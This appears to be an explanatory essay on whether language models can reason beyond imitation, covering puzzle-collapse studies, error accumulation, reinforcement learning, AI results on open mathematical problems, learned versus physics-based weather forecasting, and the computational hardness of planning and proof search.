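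Claude solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk tower, which takes 255, in 18.2% of attempts, but its accuracy collapsed at nine disks. On every puzzle, the accuracy of all the reasoning models fell to around zero once the puzzle was large enough. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for solving the tower or checkers puzzle made little difference.

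Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were badly designed. Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that holds three people can take at most five pairs across, but the Apple researchers also tested the models on six or more pairs and counted them as failing. The researchers removed these cases from their revised paper. But most models had already collapsed at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

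Lawsen also objects that the largest towers need more output than the models could produce. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, which is over the limit. The revised paper drops towers of more than 12 disks. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came at much smaller sizes, but suggests that the models chose to stop early, and quotes an output that breaks off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early doesn't explain most of the failures. On the eight-disk tower, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, when the model had used only a small part of its token limit.

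Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk tower. They usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks, so the result is weak evidence of original reasoning. But it suggests that the models could describe the method in code and failed at carrying it out move by move. People also find that difficult over hundreds of moves.

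Shojaee and colleagues excluded programs and other tools because they wanted to test the models' own reasoning. That makes sense for their purpose, but general intelligence is about which problems a system can solve, and people use tools too. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two leading models evaluated logical circuits with many layers. They got about 1% right without tools, and 44 out of 50 right when they could run code.

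Newer models still have trouble without tools. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and also found that accuracy dropped sharply as solutions became longer.

### Does a 1% error rate doom long answers?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has offered a general reason to expect such collapses. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes his argument, which is that a language model writes one token at a time, so small errors accumulate. If each step has an independent probability e of going wrong, and nothing corrects a mistake, the chance that n steps are all right is

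(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1%, 1,000 steps succeed about 0.004% of the time.

This formula can produce a collapse like the one on the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. With a 1% error rate per move, that chance is 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. A model could therefore appear to lose its ability to reason even though its error rate per move hasn't changed. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on a ten-disk tower with scrambled labels, which made memorised solutions useless. Accuracy fell as the researchers asked for more moves, and a mathematical model of small accumulating errors fitted the results.

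A single error rate doesn't explain all of Apple's results. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the formula to the same four puzzles with a 5% error rate. A model should then complete the 11 moves of River Crossing with three pairs 57% of the time, and the 31 moves of the five-disk tower 20% of the time. But Claude failed River Crossing and nearly always solved the tower. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing solutions may be rarer in the training data.

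The error rate can also vary within an answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that only a few key tokens are difficult, and that context makes the rest almost certain. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and errors elsewhere are negligible, the whole answer is right about 82% of the time.

Errors aren't independent either. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and knowledge for a long task, so they only had to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the context. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering reduced it. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that a model trained to continue text may continue a text containing mistakes by making more of them, which could explain the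 effect.

This doesn't change the chance of a perfect answer, even though it sounds worse for language models than LeCun's formula. That chance depends only on the error rate at each step when all the earlier steps are right. By the time one mistake makes others more likely, the answer has already gone wrong, so the effect matters mainly when a model has a chance to recover.

The most important assumption is that nothing corrects a mistake. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes this assumption by measuring errors so that later tokens can never undo one. That measure is appropriate if every token has to match a reference answer. But if only the final answer matters, a model can notice a mistake in its reasoning and correct it. If a model makes an error in 1% of steps but catches 90% of its errors before they do harm, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without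 an uncorrected error rises from 0.004% to 37%. If it catches 99%, the chance is 90%.

A system can also repeat each step and take a vote. With five independent attempts per step, each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 steps, and a run of 1,000 steps succeeds 99% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this approach on a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. The system made separate calls to a language model for each move, voted on the answers, and completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

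The designers had to divide the task into single moves, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi because a simple rule determines each move. Voting also works only if mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. If a model gets a particular step wrong more than half the time, and always in the same way, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Working on one move at a time has a related problem, which *LEAD* (2026) calls the "no-recovery bottleneck". A model that sees only the current position has no earlier mistakes to copy, but it also has no history it could use to detect an error.

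## Can a system trained to imitate people do better than they do?

Writing out intermediate steps lets a language model compute more, but some critics think that training it to match what people write sets a stricter limit on its ability. If 30% of people get a question wrong, a perfect imitator that samples from its own probabilities will also get it wrong 30% of the time. On this view, more data and computing could bring a model closer to human ability but never past it.

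Context raises this limit somewhat. Given the first half of a proof by a leading mathematician, a perfect imitator would most likely continue with the rest of a good proof, so it could match the best writers and not just the average one.

Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a list where each line has the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model reads the product before the primes, so it has to factor the product to predict them, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor large numbers. The lowest possible loss therefore requires abilities that no writer had. Training won't reach that loss if factoring is intractable, but the obstacle is then the difficulty of factoring rather than the fact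 that people wrote the list.

### The octopus and the parrot

A related argument is that a model can't learn what words refer to from text alone. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the things they mention, but it learns the patterns of their messages so well that it can cut the cable and reply in one speaker's place. It manages small talk, but then the other speaker writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help her because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are. They tried a similar message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies were useless.

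Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Their training text includes a great deal about bears, sticks and self-defence, whereas the octopus had only two people's conversations to learn from. Guerzhoy separates two claims in the paper. The first, which experiments can test, is that a model can't learn how the world works from text. The second is that a model without contact with the world "cannot in principle" learn meaning, whatever it writes. Even if the second claim is true, it doesn't limit which problems a model can solve.

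Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) for models that stitch together pieces of text according to how often they occur together. Guerzhoy takes this as a comparison with n-gram models, which can't add arbitrary numbers. A five-gram model predicts each token from only the previous four, so it can't work out the first digit of a sum if the numbers began 40 tokens earlier. A transformer can use both numbers, so it doesn't have this limit.

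LeCun argues in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts the effects of its possible actions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl similarly argues that intelligence requires reasoning about interventions. Guerzhoy classifies both as arguments about learning, because a large enough network could represent a world model, and the question is whether training on text would produce one.

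### Board positions and street maps

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, a board game, with each game written as a list of the squares played. The network never saw a board or the rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and in another test the researchers left all games starting with one of them out of the training data. When tested on games with that opening, the network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it couldn't have been relying on memorised games.

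The researchers then trained a second program to read the board from the network's internal numbers. It misidentified the contents of 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when it read an untrained network. When the researchers altered the internal numbers to change the colour of a disc, the network's predictions switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, so the network was using this information to make its predictions.

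In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar in a model trained on ordinary text. They estimated the latitude and longitude of places around the world using only a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. The estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in position, but they were much worse for places within New York City.

A network can also predict well without an accurate model of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always gave legal turns and reached the destination, but the maps the researchers reconstructed from their outputs included streets that don't exist. When the researchers forced a detour at 1% of turns, the success rate of a network trained on efficient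 routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. A network trained on random routes did much better, probably because it had seen more of the ways a driver can leave the usual path. Another network learned to predict planetary orbits without recovering the law of gravity.

These experiments refute the claim that training on sequences alone can never produce a world model. But a driver most needs a map when something unusual happens, and the taxi networks failed in those cases, which supports part of LeCun's concern.

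### Averaging out mistakes

A group can be more accurate than any of its members. Suppose five judges each have an independent 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. All five are right 16.8% of the time, exactly four 36.0%, and exactly three 30.9%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

A model that has learned from many judges can take such a vote by itself. If it gives the right answer a probability of 70%, it is right 70% of the time when it samples from its probabilities, and every time when it chooses the most probable answer. Lowering a setting called temperature moves the model from sampling toward always choosing the most probable answer. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 70% and 30% become about 84% and 16%. At T = 0.1, the right answer gets 99.98%.

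Zhang, Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this effect with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained transformers to predict moves in online games between players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500 against Stockfish, a chess program. The gain depended on the low temperature, which makes a model almost always choose the move it predicts is most likely. Weak players make different blunders, so the most common move in a position is often sound.

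A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not clearly surpass them, which the researchers suggest is because its data were less varied. Averaging only removes mistakes that differ from person to person. If 70% of people share a misconception, choosing the most probable answer turns a 70% error rate into 100%. A rating of 1500 is also far below a grandmaster's, which is usually at least 2500.

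### Combining what different people know

People can make a discovery by combining facts that others already know separately. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in many people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Apparently nobody had connected the two findings. Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support. A language model is trained on far more papers than any scientist reads, so it could in principle find many such connections without being better than people at any single step.

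Models can sometimes combine facts from separate documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained a language model on the distances from known cities to a city labeled only with a number. No single document gave enough information to locate the city, but the model could later identify it as Paris.

Other combinations fail unless the model writes out its steps. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models on pairs of invented facts, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born, with each fact in a separate document. When asked directly for the birthplace of the person's spouse, the models did no better than chance. They could often answer if they first wrote down who the spouse was.

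### Learning from results

Averaging and combining both start from what people already know. Reinforcement learning can go further because its reward need not depend on what a person would have done. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone, beginning with random moves. Before each move, a search explored possible continuations, guided by a neural network's estimates of which moves were promising and who would win. The search usually found better moves than the network alone would have chosen. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the game's actual winner, which made the next search stronger.

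After three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it after a day of training.

Language models can learn from checkable results in a similar way. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one method when it introduced its R1 models in January 2025. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Suppose two of ten answers are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and each wrong one scores −0.5. Training makes the tokens of answers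 with positive scores more likely and those of answers with negative scores less likely.

DeepSeek applied this to a model that had only learned to predict text, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning first. On AIME, an American competition for high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Checking mathematical proofs can also supply the reward. An early OpenAI system wrote proofs in a form that a computer can check, trained on the ones that passed, and moved on to harder statements. It proved various competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

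### Does reward create new abilities?

DeepSeek's method has no effect when all ten answers are wrong, because they all get the same score. This raises the possibility that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), where "base model" means the model before reinforcement learning. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

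pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 80% but lowers the second to zero. If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the average solve rate rises from 10.5% to 40% with one attempt per problem but falls from 96% to 50% with 256.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several open models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, one base model solved every problem its trained version solved, plus four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning they tested mostly made it easier to find solutions the base models could already produce.

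However, AIME is a poor test at such a large k. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of finding each answer in 1,024 attempts, and would solve about 19 of the 30 problems on average. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found sound reasoning for most of them, so luck doesn't explain the whole result. Wen, Liu and colleagues replied with *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME even at large k, though the researchers used another language model to judge the reasoning.

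Longer training may also give different results. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on many kinds of tasks. It learned to solve some puzzles that its base model failed on every attempt. But on some mathematics tests, the range of problems it could solve shrank, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model some simple operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying two in a row correctly. The model could then apply longer sequences of operations than it had practised. Training it to copy correct solutions did not have this effect.

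Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. In practice, training adds an ability if it makes success likely where the chance was previously too small to matter. A language model gives every possible text some probability, including every proof, just as a random Go player has some chance of playing any sequence of legal moves. If the player chooses any particular move about once in 250 turns, its chance of playing 100 particular good moves is about 10⁻²⁴⁰. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, and its training only made existing moves more likely, but the random player did not already know how to beat Lee Sedol. The training worked gradually, because each improvement made slightly better games likely enough to learn from. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that short training runs on mathematics problems often don't raise such small probabilities enough to matter.

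### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of whether a system trained to imitate people can surpass them, because the training data contain no human solution to copy. But people can easily be wrong about which problems are unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main list of Erdős problems, did not know about.

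The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) avoids this difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open that August, picking ones that were interesting and hard. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The model has no internet access and gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

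In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI tested five models on 68 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra solved one of the five in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed. A lucky guess can't pass the proof checker, so these repeated attempts measure ability better than AIME scores do. But they don't settle the pass@k dispute because Epoch didn't test Astra's base model.

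Having to write proofs in Lean probably lowers the scores. In May an OpenAI model disproved another well-known Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it also had to prove a deep theorem that the original could cite.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI, which on 6 October published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts cover 372 of them. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

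Much of this work still needs checking. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript and two others that relied on it. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics. At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers have to rely on experts for the rest, more than 200 results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious.

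A Lean proof also establishes only the statement in the code, which may differ from the one people care about. For example, in September OpenAI released a Lean proof with its solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, exists in the mathematical sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official prize problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved.

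Experts have checked the most famous result more thoroughly. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof as correct a day later.

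People contributed a good deal to this proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge adapted Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement. He replaced a step that doesn't work for whole numbers with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the Erdős problems of what a model can do alone. But Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he doesn't yet fully understand them, so Claude can't have been imitating him.

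These results refute the ceiling argument for systems that start by imitation, but they don't show that imitation alone would have been enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits both pre-training (the initial stage of learning to predict text) and reinforcement learning, and the published scores don't separate their effects. The results also don't show that models can solve most open problems, since Astra failed on 63 of the 68 Erdős conjectures even with extra attempts.

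### How much of this is still imitation?

Current systems still depend heavily on imitation. Pre-training teaches them language, mathematical concepts and many known methods. Without it, a reward for correct proofs would have almost nothing to reinforce, because a network that started from random tokens would almost never write a valid proof. Go is different because even a random player finishes every game, so every game gives a result to learn from.

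After that, "imitation" describes the systems less well. Rewarding a model for correct answers does not train it to use human methods, or even to write what people can follow. Alpöge says that a machine-written draft of the Riemann proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, which no person would write or want to read. The Ingenia theorem concerns likeness to people, so it becomes less relevant to a system as that system moves further from human methods.

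The method works best where a program can check the result, as in Go, mathematics and much of computer programming. No program can reliably check whether an essay is wise or a compromise is fair. For such tasks, developers often use people's ratings as the reward, or train a second model to predict those ratings. People can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, much as they can check the solution to a Sudoku they couldn't solve, so a system can still do better than its judges. But once the judges can't tell which of two answers is better, their ratings reward whatever looks convincing to them.

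## How do first-principles methods differ from learning from examples?

A program can check a move in Go or a step in a proof because people have written down the rules exactly. A first-principles method starts from exactly stated laws or rules and finds the answer by working out their consequences through calculation, deduction or search. For example, astronomers calculate the dates of distant eclipses from the laws of motion and the present positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. If learning from examples has a fundamental limit, first-principles methods are the obvious alternative, so it matters whether they avoid the same difficulties.

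### A falling ball

Suppose a ball is dropped from a very tall tower, and air resistance limits its speed to 30 metres per second, roughly the limit for a golf ball. A camera films the first two seconds. The ball has fallen 4.82 metres after one second and 18.35 metres after two. How far will it have fallen after ten?

Someone who knows no physics can fit a curve to the recorded distances. A simple one that passes through the starting point and both measurements is

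distance = 4.36t² + 0.46t

where t is the time in seconds. Within the filmed period the curve works well, and at 1.5 seconds it is wrong by little more than 10 centimetres. At ten seconds it gives 440 metres, when the ball has really fallen 236. The curve implies a speed of 88 metres per second by then, because the film ends long before the ball's speed levels off.

Someone who knows the physics can use an equation of motion instead:

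acceleration = 9.8 × (1 − v²/30²)

Here v is the ball's speed. Gravity alone would give an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, but air resistance reduces the acceleration until it reaches zero at a speed of 30 metres per second. A computer starts with the ball at rest and moves forward in tiny time steps, using the acceleration to update the speed and the speed to update the distance. It calculates that the ball falls 236 metres, although nobody has filmed a ball falling for that long.

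The equation still depends on data, because someone has to measure the top speed of 30 or estimate it from the film. If the two-second measurement is 10 centimetres too long, the estimated top speed rises to about 31.4 and the ten-second prediction rises to 245 metres. The error stays modest because only the top speed has to be estimated from the film, and the rest of the equation comes from the law.

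A wrong or incomplete law can do worse than the fitted curve. If the physicist forgets air resistance, the calculated distance is 4.9t², which gives 19.6 metres at two seconds and 490 at ten. The fitted curve is more accurate than this law inside and outside the filmed period.

| | Learning from examples | First-principles method |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Examples and an inductive bias | Laws or rules, and measurements of the case in question |
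| What the computer works out | A rule that fits the examples | The consequences of the laws |
| Guarantee | Few errors on average in new cases from the same source, given enough examples | The right answer wherever the laws hold, apart from measurement and rounding errors |
| Where it fails | Cases unlike the examples | Missing laws, bad measurements, or calculations that take too long |

The two approaches overlap. Physicists originally got their laws from observations, and a learner whose inductive bias favoured equations of motion might find the right one from the film.

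### Orbits without gravity

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law that also applies to falling apples and comets. Under this law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

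Researchers used Newton's laws to generate 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different imaginary solar system with up to ten planets. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems that were not in its training data accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Next, they trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. If it had learned Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. The researchers gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test, they applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none like Newton's. One contained only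 the mass of one body and left out distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

A planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the strength of the force on the planet can't be worked out from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues made the task possible by adding two known forces from each test system to the training data, which is enough to determine the unknown mass. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was again wrong.

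The study shows that this network did not use Newton's law on a new task, but it gives much weaker evidence about other networks. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbors, such as 3,000 and 3,001, and it never fully did.

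Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors during training so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes. They then looked for physical quantities in the networks' internal numbers. A network that could see 100 earlier positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. A network that could see only two positions represented the force almost perfectly. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step,

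next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

This experiment was easier than the original because every sun had the same mass, so the network didn't have to infer masses. Finding a quantity inside a network also doesn't show that the network would use it on a new task. And the researchers chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Still, the result suggests that Vafa and colleagues found a weakness in one design, and that a different inductive bias can reduce it.

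The network with 100 positions also made more accurate predictions, so training to predict ordinary orbits did not favor Newton's method over Kepler's. The difference would matter if, say, a spacecraft fired its engine, because it would leave its original ellipse but Newton's laws would still apply.

### Learned weather forecasts

Weather forecasting offers a much larger comparison. A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the laws of motion, heat and gases to calculate changes in each cell's wind, temperature and humidity over the next few minutes. It repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. For clouds and other things smaller than a cell, the model uses approximate formulas that researchers partly fit to observations, much as the falling ball needed a measured top speed.

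A learned model skips these calculations. It is a neural network, trained on decades of past weather, that predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its present state. It can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, whereas a numerical model needs a supercomputer.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned models with the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each produces an ensemble, a set of 50 or more forecasts that together show how uncertain the weather is. The researchers scored each ensemble as a whole by how far it was from the actual temperatures over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had an error score 25% lower than ECMWF's, and the other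 learned model, WeatherGen, had one 17% lower. Correcting the ECMWF forecasts with statistics from the system's past errors lowered their error score by 14%, so the physics-based system also gained from learning.

Learned weather models depend a good deal on physics. They are usually trained on ERA5, a dataset made by running ECMWF's physics-based numerical model over past decades and continually correcting it with observations. The numerical model fills gaps in the record, since nobody has measured the temperature at every point on Earth every few hours since 1979. Most learned models also start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that a numerical model helped to make. A few newer ones forecast directly from observations.

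This dependence makes it harder to say which forecast is best. Wessel and colleagues compared ERA5 with ECMWF's operational estimates, which they used as the truth in their main test. ERA5 had about 623,000 heat records in 2022, counting each grid cell and forecast time separately, and the operational estimates had 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. When judged against ERA5, ECMWF's ensemble gave better probabilities for record heat three days ahead than either learned model. The researchers therefore also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, and both learned models again did better than the ensemble.

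### Record heat and missing cyclones

The falling-ball example suggests that learned weather models should do worst on weather more extreme than any in their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, preprint August 2025), using three leading learned models and newer versions of two of them. They collected every case in 2020 where the temperature or wind speed in a grid cell broke the local record for 1979–2017, and found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind.

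In ordinary weather, most of the learned models had smaller errors than ECMWF's best single forecast, which is based on physics. But the physics-based forecast was better at predicting record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range. The further a temperature rose above the old heat record, the more the learned models underestimated it. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says they behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

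Wessel and colleagues think this comparison is unfair. The learned models in it are trained to output a single number, the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 40°C and an 80% chance of 34°C, and the local record is 38°C. The average is 35.2°C, so a forecast that gives only the average will appear to rule out a record, even if the probabilities behind it are exactly right. A physical simulation follows one possible course of the weather, so it sometimes reaches 40°C.

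Ensembles avoid this problem because they can give the record a 20% chance. In tests by Wessel and colleagues, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the ECMWF ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. For WeatherNext 2, it was 9% to 17%. This is good evidence that current learned models can handle record heat, though it covers only one year and one kind of weather.

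This doesn't show that learned weather models can predict conditions they have never encountered. A temperature that breaks the record in London is common in Seville, so a model may have seen many similar days elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues mention that a learned model predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because the rainfall resembled extreme rain in other regions.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025). They retrained a weather network on data with all cyclones of Category 3 and above removed. It forecast ordinary weather about as well as before but could not forecast Category 5 storms, the strongest class. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the network kept some of its skill at forecasting them there, so it could apply what it had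 learned from storms in other basins. A numerical model does not need examples of strong storms, because the same equations apply to weak and strong ones.

Later successes with cyclones don't contradict this. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested learned models on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally, but their training data included strong storms. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) withheld the most extreme storms from training, and its model still generated storms in the missing range. However, generating plausible storms is easier than forecasting a particular one. For now, the removal experiment is the clearest evidence of a limit on learned forecasts, though it tested only one network.

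### When the rules are known but the answer is hard

Even with perfect laws, working out their consequences can take too long. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, given exact rules for what each action does. If n yes-or-no facts describe the world, there are 2ⁿ possible situations, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them. For example, a planner that knows the rules of the Tower of Hanoi could never finish writing out the moves for 100 disks.

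Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists, in a standard way of describing actions, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, so planning in general is at least as hard as SAT. Many practical cases are easier. For example, a robot can rearrange stacks of blocks by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the stacks it needs, though finding the *shortest* plan is NP-hard.

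Exact reasoning about probabilities has the same problem. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating a probability in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain facts depend on which others, is NP-hard. One can see why by tossing a fair coin for each variable in this formula from earlier:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

Two of the eight outcomes make it true, so its probability is exactly 25%. A formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when this probability is above zero, so a fast way to calculate such probabilities would also solve SAT. Tossing the coins 10,000 times would usually give an estimate within a percentage point, which is enough for many purposes. But for a formula with 100 variables and one satisfying assignment, the probability is about 10⁻³⁰, and no feasible number of tosses would distinguish that from zero.

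Searching for proofs can be harder still. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it follows from given axioms. A program that checks every possible proof in order of length will eventually find a proof if there is one, but may run forever if there isn't. Some simpler theories have a decision method, but it can be too slow to use. Dean and Naibo show this in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* with arithmetic that has addition but no multiplication, where deciding some fairly short statements takes longer than any real computer could run.

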